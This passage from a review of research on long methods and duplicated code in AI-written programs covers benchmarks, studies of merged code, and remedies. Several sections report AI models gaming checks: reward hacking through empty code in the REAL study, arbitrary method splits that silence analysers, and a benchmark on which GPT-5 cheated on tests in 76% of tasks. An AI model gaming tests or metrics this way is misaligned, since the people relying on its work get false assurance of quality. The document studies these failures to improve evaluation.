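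Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a larger revision, released in October. It keeps the maintainers' rubrics and the rule that a blocked patch scores zero, but draws on 55% more projects and adds security fixes and speed improvements. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blockers.

Adding blockers can lower a model's score even if its code is no worse. If a patch had an independent 95% chance of passing each blocker, it would pass all of them 60% of the time with ten blockers and 49% of the time with fourteen. The table shows how eight models did on both versions.

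| Model | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's own comparison, which lists Fable 5.2 at "Xhigh" effort and Carbon at "Medium". At its maximum effort setting, Fable 5.2 scored lower than at Xhigh and cost an average of $44.70 per task.

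Ignoring the benchmark's versions would give a misleading history of the Fable models. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports a score of 29.3% for Fable 5, apparently on Diamond, since its 13.4% for Opus 4.8 matches the table above. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports 50.9% for Fable 5.1 on version 1.1's Main set. The scores of 29.3%, 50.9% and 49.1% come from three different sets of tasks, so they don't show a large gain followed by a slight decline.

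Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, because it trains SWE-2 and sells Devin. It also keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether the rubrics favour its products. The published scores are somewhat reassuring, because the revision didn't help Cognition's own model. SWE-2 ranks third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0.

### Changing the requirements

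Good structure should make a program easier to change, and a benchmark can test this directly. The comparison between MapCoder and GPT-4o-mini described earlier comes from MaintainBench, which Wang and colleagues built from 170 Python problems in five existing benchmarks. They altered the problems in four ways, for a total of more than 500 new ones. Here is how each kind of change might apply to the order report:

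| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| New feature | Produce a yearly summary that calls the existing report |
| New interface | Accept a currency as a second input |
| New data structure | Store each order as a tuple instead of a dictionary |
| Error handling | Reject an order with a negative quantity |

GPT-4o drafted the altered problems, along with solutions and tests. Wang and colleagues ran the solutions against the tests and had experts correct any that failed.

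The last two changes in the table would favour the helper version of the order report. A check for negative quantities could go in `order_total` just once, but the long version would need it in each of the three loops or in a new loop before them. The currency change might affect both versions equally if it only adds a symbol to the printed amounts.

In principle, Wang and colleagues want to measure the total effort of maintaining a program through a long series of changes:

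total effort = E[M₁ + γM₂ + γ²M₃ + …]

Here M₁ is the effort of the first change, M₂ the effort of the second, and so on. E is the average over possible series of changes, and γ discounts later effort. Simulating endless changes is impossible, so MaintainBench keeps only the first term and averages it over several alternative changes.

Measuring only the first change misses damage that builds up over later ones. If one program takes two hours for each of three changes, and another takes two hours, then four, then eight, both get the same score on the first change. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total effort is about 5.4 hours for the first program and 12.1 for the second. SlopCodeBench follows programs through more changes, but it doesn't have the same model update different agents' programs.

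MaintainBench is also limited by its small problems. A language model asked to update a 22-line program can easily rewrite all of it, and then the original structure hardly matters. In a program of several thousand lines, a model is more likely to have to work with the existing structure.

Wang and colleagues' own multi-agent system, MaintainCoder, did best on their benchmark. They report the improvement as "more than 60%" in their summary but "up to +60%" in their list of contributions. MaintainCoder plans a program's classes before writing any code, but it also gets a test case for debugging its first program. A program that is correct to begin with is easier to update correctly, so the improvement may not be due entirely to better structure.

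Another benchmark, *Needle in the Repo* (2026), is designed to assess the maintainability of models' edits to whole repositories. The paper argues that researchers should ask whether an edit will "preserve the structural conditions that make future change possible".

### Can a language model judge readability?

FrontierCode uses a language model to check its code-quality criteria, and other researchers use models to score readability directly. Both methods are much cheaper than paying people to read every program, but they work only if the model's judgements resemble people's.

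How closely a model's scores match people's depends on the task. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) compared the two on several software tasks. For translating code between programming languages, the best method had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores. For summaries of code, the correlations barely reached 0.3, and some were negative. Close agreement on translation therefore doesn't show that a model can judge whether a method is too long.

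Combining several judgements can bring automated scores closer to human ones. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) presents SWE-Judge, which does this for generated code and repairs. On all four datasets, it agreed with human scores better than every other method tested. The improvements ranged from 5.9% to 183.8%, but a large improvement over a poor method can still leave a judge far from human opinion.

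Readability scores are especially hard to validate because people disagree about which code is readable. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) cites earlier studies in which individual raters' scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average rating. A model that reached 0.5 would therefore agree with the group about as well as a typical human rater. For the same paper, Java developers rated 120 AI-written methods, and existing readability formulas generally correlated fairly weakly with their ratings.

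Judges can also have consistent biases. Kadam notes that language models used as judges tend to score longer answers higher. If that bias extends to code, a judge might score the long order report above the helper version and so reward the defects it is supposed to detect. The judge's choice between two programs may also depend on which comes first. Researchers can test for this by swapping the order and checking whether the verdict stays the same.

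Language model judges and analysers can rate the same code differently. In Kadam's experiments, repeatedly giving four models an analyser's warnings reduced the number of issues in their code, but a language model judge rated the resulting code lower for all four. Only human readers could determine whether the models had fixed warnings in ways that made the code worse or the judge was wrong.

FrontierCode's design should reduce some of these problems. Checking whether every line of a warning goes through `LOG_WARNING()` depends much less on taste than rating a program's readability out of ten. The four calibration solutions also show whether a rubric ranks patches as its author intended. But Lu and colleagues don't report how often the language model's verdicts match the maintainers'.

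### Asking for quality changes what is measured

If the prompt asks for short methods, the score measures how well a model follows that instruction rather than what it does by default. The SlopCodeBench scores with the standard and anti-slop prompts are both useful, but only the standard-prompt scores show default behavior.

Testing models with an explicit quality instruction can rank them differently from testing them without one. Suppose a benchmark's prompts tell two models to keep every method under 20 lines, and both comply on 95% of tasks. Without the instruction, one model still keeps its methods that short on 90% of tasks, and the other on only 40%. The benchmark would rate them equal, but users who didn't mention method length would get long methods much more often from the second model.

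Refactoring benchmarks are an extreme case, because restructuring is the whole task. The jsonschema task is partly like this, since its description includes instructions to create the shared helper and use it everywhere. An agent that does this well can carry out the refactoring, but might never have suggested it. Testing that would require a task that requests a new feature, with a check on whether the agent creates a helper without being told to.

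FrontierCode falls between these two kinds of test. The agent gets the project's written rules for style and testing, but the task descriptions are only about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, so the agent has to infer much of what the maintainer wants. Cognition lists reusing existing abstractions among the preferences users often leave unstated.

Version 2.0 also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. In one kind of task, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program, and the agent has to fix it and also find and fix the same bug in a closely related part. This tests whether an agent can cope with the main danger of clones, which is that a change reaches one copy but not the other. It doesn't test whether the agent creates new clones.

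## What does such code cost after it is merged?

Nobody knows how much extra maintenance work overlong methods and duplicated code from language models cause, because most studies of merged code use broader measures of quality. Open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor produced code faster for about two months, but their code stayed more complex after the speedup ended. In a controlled experiment, people showed no sign of taking longer to extend code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Agents also build on their own earlier changes about as well as on the developers' code, as long as those changes work.

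### A short gain in speed

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopt a tool with the change in similar projects that don't. The comparison group is needed because projects change even without the tool. If, for example, warnings rise by 50 in the adopting projects and by 20 in the others, the estimated effect of the tool is 30 additional warnings. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted the tool.

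The researchers found 806 GitHub projects with Cursor configuration files, most of which were added between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones without such files. They used SonarQube to measure the code each month.

| Measure | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Analyser warnings | +30.3% |
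| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity persisted.

Complexity here is the total for the whole project, so it tends to rise as a project grows. In a second model that held project size constant, adopting Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from having more code, while some of the extra complexity comes from how the code is written.

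In the same model, complexity appears to slow later work. The paper states that doubling complexity cuts the lines added the next month by 64.5%, but the coefficient in its table implies about 39%. Even so, complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel the boost from Cursor, so He and colleagues doubt that complexity fully explains the loss of speed. They suspect that many developers stopped using Cursor, and projects did keep a gain in speed in months when developers were still editing its configuration files. Lines added are also a poor measure of progress, since the helper version of the order report does the same job as the long one in about half the lines.

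The 95% confidence interval for duplication runs from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 17%, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate increase. SonarQube usually ignores repeated passages shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens, so it would miss the 26-token copies in the order report.

Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so these figures compare using Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with working without AI. The models behind Cursor have also improved a lot since then.

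### Do the problems stay in the code?

A code smell does little harm if someone removes it the next day. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked the issues introduced by 302,579 commits in 6,299 GitHub projects, all crediting one of five AI assistants. They ran analysers on each changed file before and after the commit, then checked whether the new issues remained in the project's latest version.

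About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and 89% of the issues were code smells. Of the trackable issues, 22.7% were still in the code. The share was almost the same for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that most issues that disappear do so early and that the rest tend to stay, although the older commits came from earlier tools and partly different projects.

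An issue can also disappear because someone deleted or rewrote the code around it for another reason. Without a comparison with human-written code, there is no way to tell whether 22.7% is high.

The study provides little evidence about long methods or duplication. The most common smells were overly broad exception handling and unused variables. The analysers checked each changed file separately, so they couldn't detect code copied from another file. Liu and colleagues also counted an issue as new only if it was on a line the commit had changed. Pylint reports an overlong function at its first line, so if an agent pushed a function over the limit by adding statements further down, the study would not count it as new.

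#### Differences between agents

Maintainers sometimes have to undo a merged change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests by people and five agents for 90 days. Projects reverted 11.5% of the human pull requests, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot were between 10.5% and 12.5%, not significantly different from the human rate.

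An average for "AI code" would hide other differences between the agents. Suspicious security patterns appeared in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests, 9.5% of Claude Code's and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's typical pull request had code nested four levels deep, compared with three for the other agents and for people.

The comparison with people is less reliable. The human pull requests came from 810 projects, but most of the agents' came from other projects, which may revert changes more or less often. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages on later commits to a pull request's most-changed file, and some of those commits may have undone a different change. The agents' tasks were not assigned at random, so Codex may have had easier work.

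Claude Code's lower rate of follow-up commits per changed line mostly reflects the larger size of its pull requests. Its code had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for human code. Its typical pull request changed 495 lines and the typical human one changed 52, so these rates correspond to about 2.5 and 2.8 follow-up commits per pull request.

Kraishan concludes that the maintenance burden many people feared had not appeared within 90 days. He didn't measure duplication, and 90 days is a short time in which to judge it. If a shop's code contains three copies of a discount rule, the duplication causes no extra work until the discount changes and someone has to update all three.

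### What developers say they had to fix

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, studied which problems developers blame on AI. They compiled a list of 87 types of issue from commits described in their messages as fixes to AI-written code, conversations in which ChatGPT had apologised for a mistake, and interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools. The table compares duplication with some of the most common types.

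| Type of issue | Commits | ChatGPT exchanges | Interview passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm or strategy | 7 | 54 | 10 | 71 |
| Use of a function or attribute that doesn't exist | 15 | 47 | 6 | 68 |
| Unhandled unusual case | 13 | 25 | 6 | 44 |
| Incomplete feature | 8 | 27 | 9 | 44 |
| Duplicated or unneeded code | 7 | 9 | 10 | 26 |

Duplicated or unneeded code accounts for only about 3% of the evidence, but half of the interviewees mentioned it, about as many as mentioned incomplete features (50%) or wrong algorithms (45%). One possible reason is that a wrong algorithm needs fixing immediately, whereas a developer can notice a duplicate and leave it in place. A developer who does remove a duplicate may also not mention AI in the commit message.

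Some of the duplicates were trivial, such as the same statement on two consecutive lines. Others repeated existing code that could have been reused. In one conversation, a developer complained that ChatGPT had written a second version of an existing component called `PromptDescriptorViewer`.

The list has no separate type for long methods. Some may be counted among the cases where developers said that code needed cleaning up, but the published counts don't show how many. In one conversation, ChatGPT created an overlong method while fixing a method that had too many inputs.

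### Is the code harder for people to change?

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether using AI to write code affects how easily other people can extend it. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a recipe website written in Java, either with an AI assistant or without one. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of those programs at random and added another feature without AI.

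| Result of the second phase | Code first extended with AI | Code first extended without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeScene health score (out of 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (out of 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For time, the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster with the AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, which is compatible with a large time saving or a moderate slowdown. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 participants in the second phase but had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Many participants also took breaks, and the researchers had to rely on participants' own estimates of their working time.

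Participants who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex method worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% in the other group, often by adding a condition to a search method that already had several. But they also removed complex methods more often (20% against 9%). Participants who had worked without AI in the first phase tended to divide their code into smaller methods. New duplication was about equally common in both groups.

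The website started with only about 2,500 lines, and each program went through one further change. The experiment took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The experiment is good evidence against a large, immediate penalty for AI-assisted code, but it can't show what happens after an agent has made twenty changes to the same program.

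### Does structure matter if agents do the maintenance?

If agents take over maintenance, long methods and clones might not matter much, because agents read quickly and could clean up the code when it became a problem. This depends on whether agents can reliably change badly structured code.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that structure matters little to agents. The study used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The table shows how often the program then passed the tests for the new task and all earlier tasks.

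| State of the agent's earlier work | Comparisons | Starting from developers' changes | Starting from the agent's own changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Agents did much worse overall when they started from their own code than from the developers' code, because of bugs they had left behind. When their earlier changes worked, they did about as well with either. Pan and colleagues advise teams to keep the earlier tests passing rather than "reviewing agent code for style or structural drift".

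The evidence does not fully support that advice. Each program contained at most two earlier changes by an agent, and the developers' versions of these changes typically altered only 17 lines. This leaves little opportunity for a method to become very long or for clones to build up.

One of the paper's examples shows how structure can matter even when the tests pass. Claude Code had to make a program work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers had defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only some of the places that used it. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next, but code added later relied on the old name and failed in the agent's version. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the developers had written the later code to fit their own solution, but the problem still resembles that of the copied discount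 rule.

#### Can agents clean up cheaply?

Agents already do a lot of cleaning up. In the study by Liu and colleagues, AI-assisted commits removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748. But the method favours removals, because a new smell counted only if it was on a changed line, while any old smell that disappeared counted as fixed. The totals are so close that this bias could determine which is larger. Many of these smells, such as unused variables, are also much easier to fix than a 200-line method.

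Restructuring code is harder. Agents succeeded at it in the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, but only on small programs they had written themselves. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) divides code into healthy and unhealthy groups using CodeScene's score and reports how often models broke programs while refactoring them. The table shows results for three of the models.

| Model | Broke healthy code | Broke unhealthy code |
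|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT | 35.9% | 47.0% |

All five medium-sized models in the study broke unhealthy code significantly more often than healthy code. Claude Sonnet, the strongest model in the table, had a 17% lower failure rate on healthy code, but the difference was not significant. The study tested Claude on only 1,000 programs, compared with 5,000 for each of the other two, and a sample that small can't show whether a difference of this size is real. The result therefore leaves open whether better models can cope with poor structure.

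Poor structure may also make agents more expensive to run. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 pull requests written by agents, found that each review pass by an agent cost more when the code was unhealthy. The extra cost was associated with large files whose parts had little to do with each other. Splitting a long method into helpers within the same file might therefore save little.

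Clean-up also has to be complete. According to *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of large refactorings, agents most often failed because they changed only some of the affected places. They usually found the main files but missed some of the code that called the changed functions, or settings and tests that also needed updating. The researchers compared the correct solution with edits by two agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models may be more thorough. But an agent that can miss places needing the same change can also miss a copy of a discount rule.

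These findings are compatible with Pan and colleagues' results. An agent may easily make a 17-line change to a small working program, yet break a large, tangled file when restructuring it. People may also need good structure for reasons that agents don't share. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* warns that if developers tune quality metrics to reduce agents' token use, the metrics could stop reflecting what makes code manageable for the people responsible for it.

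## What reduces long methods and duplication?

The most direct evidence supports two simple remedies. Chapados and colleagues almost eliminated highly complex functions by telling agents which of their functions were too complex, and Ma and colleagues more than doubled reuse by giving an agent a list of its earlier functions. Most other studies count analyser warnings of every kind, so they can't show whether a remedy shortened methods or reduced duplication. By that broader measure, few techniques beat generating several programs and keeping the cleanest one.

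### Comparing remedies at equal cost

Many remedies call the model several times, and extra calls can improve the code by themselves. A fair test therefore gives the baseline the same number of calls. Kadam did this with a method called best-of-n, which works in four steps:

1. The model writes n programs from the same prompt.
2. A script discards any program that fails the example tests in the task description.
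3. Analysers check the remaining programs, and the script adds up their warnings, giving some more weight than others.
4. The script keeps the program with the lowest total.

Suppose a model repeats the shop's discount rule in 60% of its programs. If it writes four independent programs, the chance that all four repeat the rule is 0.6⁴, or 13%, so there is usually at least one without the duplication. Choosing that program reliably requires an analyser that detects the duplication in the others. With its default settings, jscpd would miss the 26-token copies in the order report, so a script that relied on it would have no basis for choosing the helper version.

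Kadam tested ten techniques, including best-of-n, on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4, with budgets of up to 16 calls. The table shows results for the larger Gemma model, which has 31 billion parameters. The last two columns give results with four calls, except in the first row. In those columns, instruction, planning, style advice and training are combined with best-of-n, which chooses among four programs.

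| Remedy | Warnings per 1,000 lines, one call | Warnings per 1,000 lines, four calls | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | – | 9.83 | 3.74 |
| Instruction to write good code | 33.6 | 24.7 | 8.94 | 4.03 |
| Planning before coding | 27.8 | 23.6 | 8.96 | 4.03 |
| Retrieved style advice | 28.4 | 20.1 | 8.60 | 4.16 |
| Self-revision | – | 24.6 | 9.15 | 4.21 |
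| Separate reviewer | – | 23.1 | 8.82 | 4.16 |
| Analyser feedback | – | 10.2 | 9.01 | 3.94 |
| Best-of-n alone | – | 19.2 | 8.86 | 4.48 |
| Training on clean programs | 24.8 | 16.7 | 8.46 | 4.54 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse programs | 20.6 | 15.1 | 8.73 | 4.51 |
| Reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 12.9 | 8.39 | 4.51 |

Only analyser feedback and the three kinds of training clearly reduced warnings more than best-of-n did. On complexity, every remedy was within 0.5 points of best-of-n, well inside the 0.92 margin of error. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, gave best-of-n a higher score than any remedy except training.

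Kadam also compared the techniques on four measures that best-of-n does not use to choose a program. Across the four models, none of the six remedies that don't change the model's weights clearly beat best-of-n in more than 3 of 16 comparisons. But two of the four measures concern security, and the case for best-of-n is weaker for structure than the overall result suggests. On cognitive complexity, the measure closest to method structure, planning and a separate reviewer each clearly beat best-of-n on two of the four models and clearly lost on none.

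The comparison also slightly favours best-of-n because self-revision, the reviewer and analyser feedback could stop early and, on average, used only about 60% of their allotted calls.

Choosing a better model can reduce warnings as much as best-of-n. With no remedy applied, 13 models produced between 21.1 and 29.2 warnings per thousand lines, a difference of about 8. Best-of-n with four programs instead of one removed 6 to 8 warnings per thousand lines on the four main models.

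#### What the comparison leaves out

Kadam did not measure method length or duplication separately. The only length figure is the average number of lines per program, which ranged from 31 to 50 in the maintainability tests. Programs that short can rarely contain a very long method. Kadam also tried the remedies on tasks in real repositories, but scored those runs only for correctness.

The experiments accompany the review of 628 studies cited earlier. Kadam is the review's only author and used Claude Opus 5.5 to screen 6,942 records and extract results from the papers. A colleague who rechecked samples without seeing the model's answers agreed with 91.4% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts and 80.1% of those based on full papers, but disagreed about the direction of 21% of the reported effects. The review also excluded 687 of the 1,777 reports it sought because their full text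 was unavailable. These problems affect the review's counts of published findings more than they affect the new experiments.

Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the tested models, so it judged its own code. A judge model from another company broadly agreed with its judgments. Human raters did too, but they all worked at the author's company. The human ratings showed no clear difference between best-of-n and any other technique.

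### One winner among 66 techniques

In a second experiment, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. Only 15 targeted readability or maintainability, and the rest targeted speed or security. By their point estimates, 51 of the 66 improved their targets over a single program. But compared with best-of-n on each target's main measure, one technique was clearly better, 22 were clearly worse and 43 showed no clear difference.

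The single winner could easily be due to chance. With a 95% interval, a technique no better than best-of-n has about a 2.5% chance of appearing clearly better, so 66 such techniques would produce about 1.7 false winners on average (66 × 0.025).

CodeChain encourages models to write helper functions. The model first writes several solutions divided into small functions. CodeChain then groups similar functions, picks a representative of each group, and has the model write a new solution using the representatives. The resulting code scored 8.18 out of 10 on Pylint, compared with 7.69 for best-of-n, but a Pylint score doesn't show whether methods became shorter or duplication decreased.

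MaintainCoder, which plans a program's classes before writing code, scored 7.77. That is not clearly better than best-of-n, even though MaintainCoder averaged 6.8 calls and best-of-n averaged 4.2.

### Instructions and examples

With one call, adding a quality instruction increased warnings for all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines, and made the programs 9% to 14% longer. This seems to conflict with SlopCodeBench, where the anti-slop prompt lowered both erosion and verbosity.

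The difference may come from the baseline prompts. In the maintainability tests, every prompt already contained a requirement from the benchmark, such as a length limit or a number of modules, and Kadam tested adding a general instruction to it. SlopCodeBench's standard prompt didn't mention quality. The anti-slop prompt also named specific defects, including functions that do too much.

Giving a model a long list of requirements can backfire. In RACE, a benchmark that Kadam reviews, almost every model scored near zero for code that was both correct and met the requirements when prompts contained five of them. A team that cares most about duplication may therefore do better with one instruction to search for an existing function before writing a new one than with a complete style guide.

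In another study in the review, giving the model examples of solved tasks raised pass rates but added code smells. Describing the model as a programmer who follows good maintenance practices reduced smells and complexity but slightly lowered correctness.

### Feedback from an analyser or the model itself

An analyser loop runs a tool on the model's program, then prompts the model to revise the program using some of the warnings. Kadam's version passes on at most three warnings per round, with security warnings first. It keeps a revision only if the program still passes the example tests and has fewer warnings.

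Compared with a single program, this cut maintainability warnings per thousand lines by 61% to 64% on all four models, but it didn't consistently reduce cognitive complexity. This result and the judge's lower ratings described earlier suggest that the models mostly fixed what the analyser flagged without improving the code in other ways.

The loop had little opportunity to shorten methods. Pylint, one of its analysers, allows 50 statements in a function by default, and a typical program in this experiment has fewer lines than that. A loop can reduce long methods only if its analyser has a suitable limit, and duplication only if the analyser compares new code with the rest of the project. Chapados and colleagues' feedback may have worked so well because it listed the functions with a complexity above 6 instead of passing on general warnings.

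In self-revision, the model criticises its own program and then rewrites it, without an analyser. With four calls, self-revision left 4.2 to 5.4 more warnings per thousand lines than best-of-n on each of the four models. A model that missed a repeated rule while writing may miss it again while reviewing. CodeChain avoids part of this problem by giving the model specific functions to reuse.

### Finding helpers before writing new ones

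A retrieval system searches a project for relevant functions and adds them to the prompt. If a programmer asks for code to create an invoice, for example, the system could find `order_total` and include its name, inputs and purpose. This addresses the most obvious cause of duplication, which is that the model has no information about the existing function.

A3-CodGen is a system of this kind in Kadam's review. Without it, GPT-3.5 reused none of the relevant local functions and wrote redundant new ones. With it, reuse reached an F1 score of 0.589. F1 combines the share of reused functions that were relevant (precision) with the share of relevant functions that the model reused (recall):

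F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model calls five existing functions, three of them relevant, and the project has six relevant ones, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/6 and F1 is about 0.55. A model that scores 0.589 therefore still misses many relevant functions or calls unsuitable ones.

Retrieval can also encourage copying. In CodeRAG-Bench, another benchmark in the review, models copied functions from the retrieved code and sometimes made programs more complicated than necessary. Ma and colleagues found that providing functions' complete source code did not increase reuse, so their results suggest providing a list of functions with descriptions and an instruction to call them. Kadam's own retrieval test doesn't address this, because it retrieved style advice and secure examples, not a project's helpers.

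Another technique, RPG, reduces repetition while the model is generating code. It uses the programming language's grammar to detect repeated structures, then makes the tokens that would continue them less likely. On code from real repositories, it lowered a repetition score from 0.631 to 0.335, slightly better than the 0.358 achieved by an ordinary penalty on repeated tokens. Neither method can prevent a model from duplicating a helper function it has never seen.

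### A separate refactoring pass

A team can also let the model write working code first, then ask it to refactor. Early results were poor. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (Nunes, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) tested Copilot Chat and Llama 3.1 70B on repairing 127 issues that SonarQube had found in ten open-source Java projects. The study also tested Llama a second time with three examples of similar code before and after refactoring.

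| Result | Copilot Chat | Llama, no examples | Llama, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed without a new problem | 41 | 38 | 57 |
| Issue remained | 23 | 22 | 12 |
| Code did not compile | 32 | 42 | 37 |
| Tests failed | 9 | 19 | 18 |
| New maintainability issue | 6 | 5 | 0 |

In the remaining cases, the system suggested no change. The examples probably helped because they showed the kind of repair needed, unlike examples that show only how to solve a programming task.

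Even the best setup fixed fewer than half of the issues, and 43% of its attempts didn't compile or failed tests. But when Nunes and colleagues showed students 51 successful repairs, the students generally found them more readable than the original code. The abstract gives the share who did as 68.63% of the 45 participants, which isn't a whole number of people but matches 35 of the 51 repairs.

Only some of the issues are relevant here. Twenty-six concerned methods with high cognitive complexity, 19 concerned repeated text such as error messages, and five concerned branches with identical code. None of the selected rules covered method length or larger clones.

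Newer systems do better on individual warnings. In one study that Kadam lists, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini had up to 40 attempts to repair SonarQube issues and received the reason for each rejection. About 97% of its repairs were plausible and 86% were correct. Some plausible repairs were therefore wrong, which is a reason to keep reviewing repairs that look successful.

Larger refactorings remain harder, according to other recent benchmarks in the review. SWE-Refactor contains 1,099 refactorings from Java projects, and an agent using Codex succeeded on 39.4% of those that combined several changes. On SmellBench, which adds 294 code smells to existing code, the best score for removing them was 50.34.

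### Training with quality rewards

The last three rows of the earlier table show what happened when Kadam trained the model instead of changing how people use it. For reinforcement learning, the reward was

reward = 1 if the program passes its tests and has no analyser warnings, otherwise 0

If the analysers included a clone detector sensitive enough to find the repeated discount rule, only the version of the order report that uses a helper would earn a reward of 1. Training could then favour reuse without requiring extra calls each time someone uses the model.

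Kadam's reward reduced warnings, but it did not clearly change complexity or the judge's score compared with best-of-n without training. The larger Gemma model's pass rate on HumanEval+ fell from 96.1% with no remedy to 88.3% after reinforcement learning with best-of-n. The model showed no clear loss on programming contests held after its training ended, so the drop on HumanEval+ may reflect memorised problems or an unusually high starting score.

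Training on cleaner code is another option. When Kadam trained the same model on code with the smells removed, its Pylint score with one call rose from 6.83 to 7.21. Best-of-n scored higher, at 7.69, but it requires generating four programs for every task.

A quality reward needs a correctness test alongside it. The REAL paper, which presents a training method, reports that "optimizing for code quality alone leads to reward hacking". The model learned to produce empty code or comments, which gave the analyser nothing to flag. REAL therefore combines the quality reward with unit tests. However, its maintainability check looks for data type errors, so it provides no evidence about long methods or duplication.

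### Improving the score without improving the code

A model can also satisfy a length rule without fixing the underlying problem. Suppose an analyser flags the 22-line order report because its limit is 20 lines. The model could move the last part into another method:

```python
def order_report(orders):
    lines = []
    # The customer and revenue loops stay here, unchanged.
    return finish_report(orders, lines)

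def finish_report(orders, lines):
    largest = 0
    for order in orders:
        amount = order["price"] * order["quantity"]
        if amount >= 100:
            amount = amount * 0.9
        largest = max(largest, amount)
    lines.append(f"Largest order: {largest:.2f}")
    return lines
```

With its two loops written out, the first method has 15 lines. The warning disappears, but the program still contains three copies of the discount rule:

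| | Original | Arbitrary split | Helper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest method | 22 lines | 15 lines | 7 lines |
| Highest cyclomatic complexity | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Copies of the discount rule | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The split may even make the next change harder, because a programmer who edits the discount in `order_report` can now miss the copy in another method. Duplication scores have a similar weakness. Renaming `total` in the revenue loop would remove the only exact four-line clone, but the program would still repeat the same rule three times.

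One study in Kadam's review reports that output with almost no code had no smells and received a Maintainability Index of 100%. The index's formula gives short programs higher scores whether or not they work. In another study, human reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed an analyser's checks.

Best-of-n may have the same problem. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 16, the larger Gemma model's pass rate on HumanEval+ fell from 96.1% to 90.9%. Kadam suggests that the script increasingly chose minimal programs that passed the few example tests but failed the hidden ones.

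Most of the large reductions in complexity that Chapados and colleagues examined were sensible, so gaming isn't inevitable. But they had to read the code to learn this, because they couldn't tell from the scores alone.

### Checks for a team

A refactoring should be considered only if the code still passes its tests. In the study by Nunes and colleagues, compiling the code and running the tests would have stopped between 41 and 61 of the 127 attempted repairs, depending on the setup. The agent should not be able to change the tests used to check its work. Kadam cites a benchmark designed to catch models that exploit tests, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

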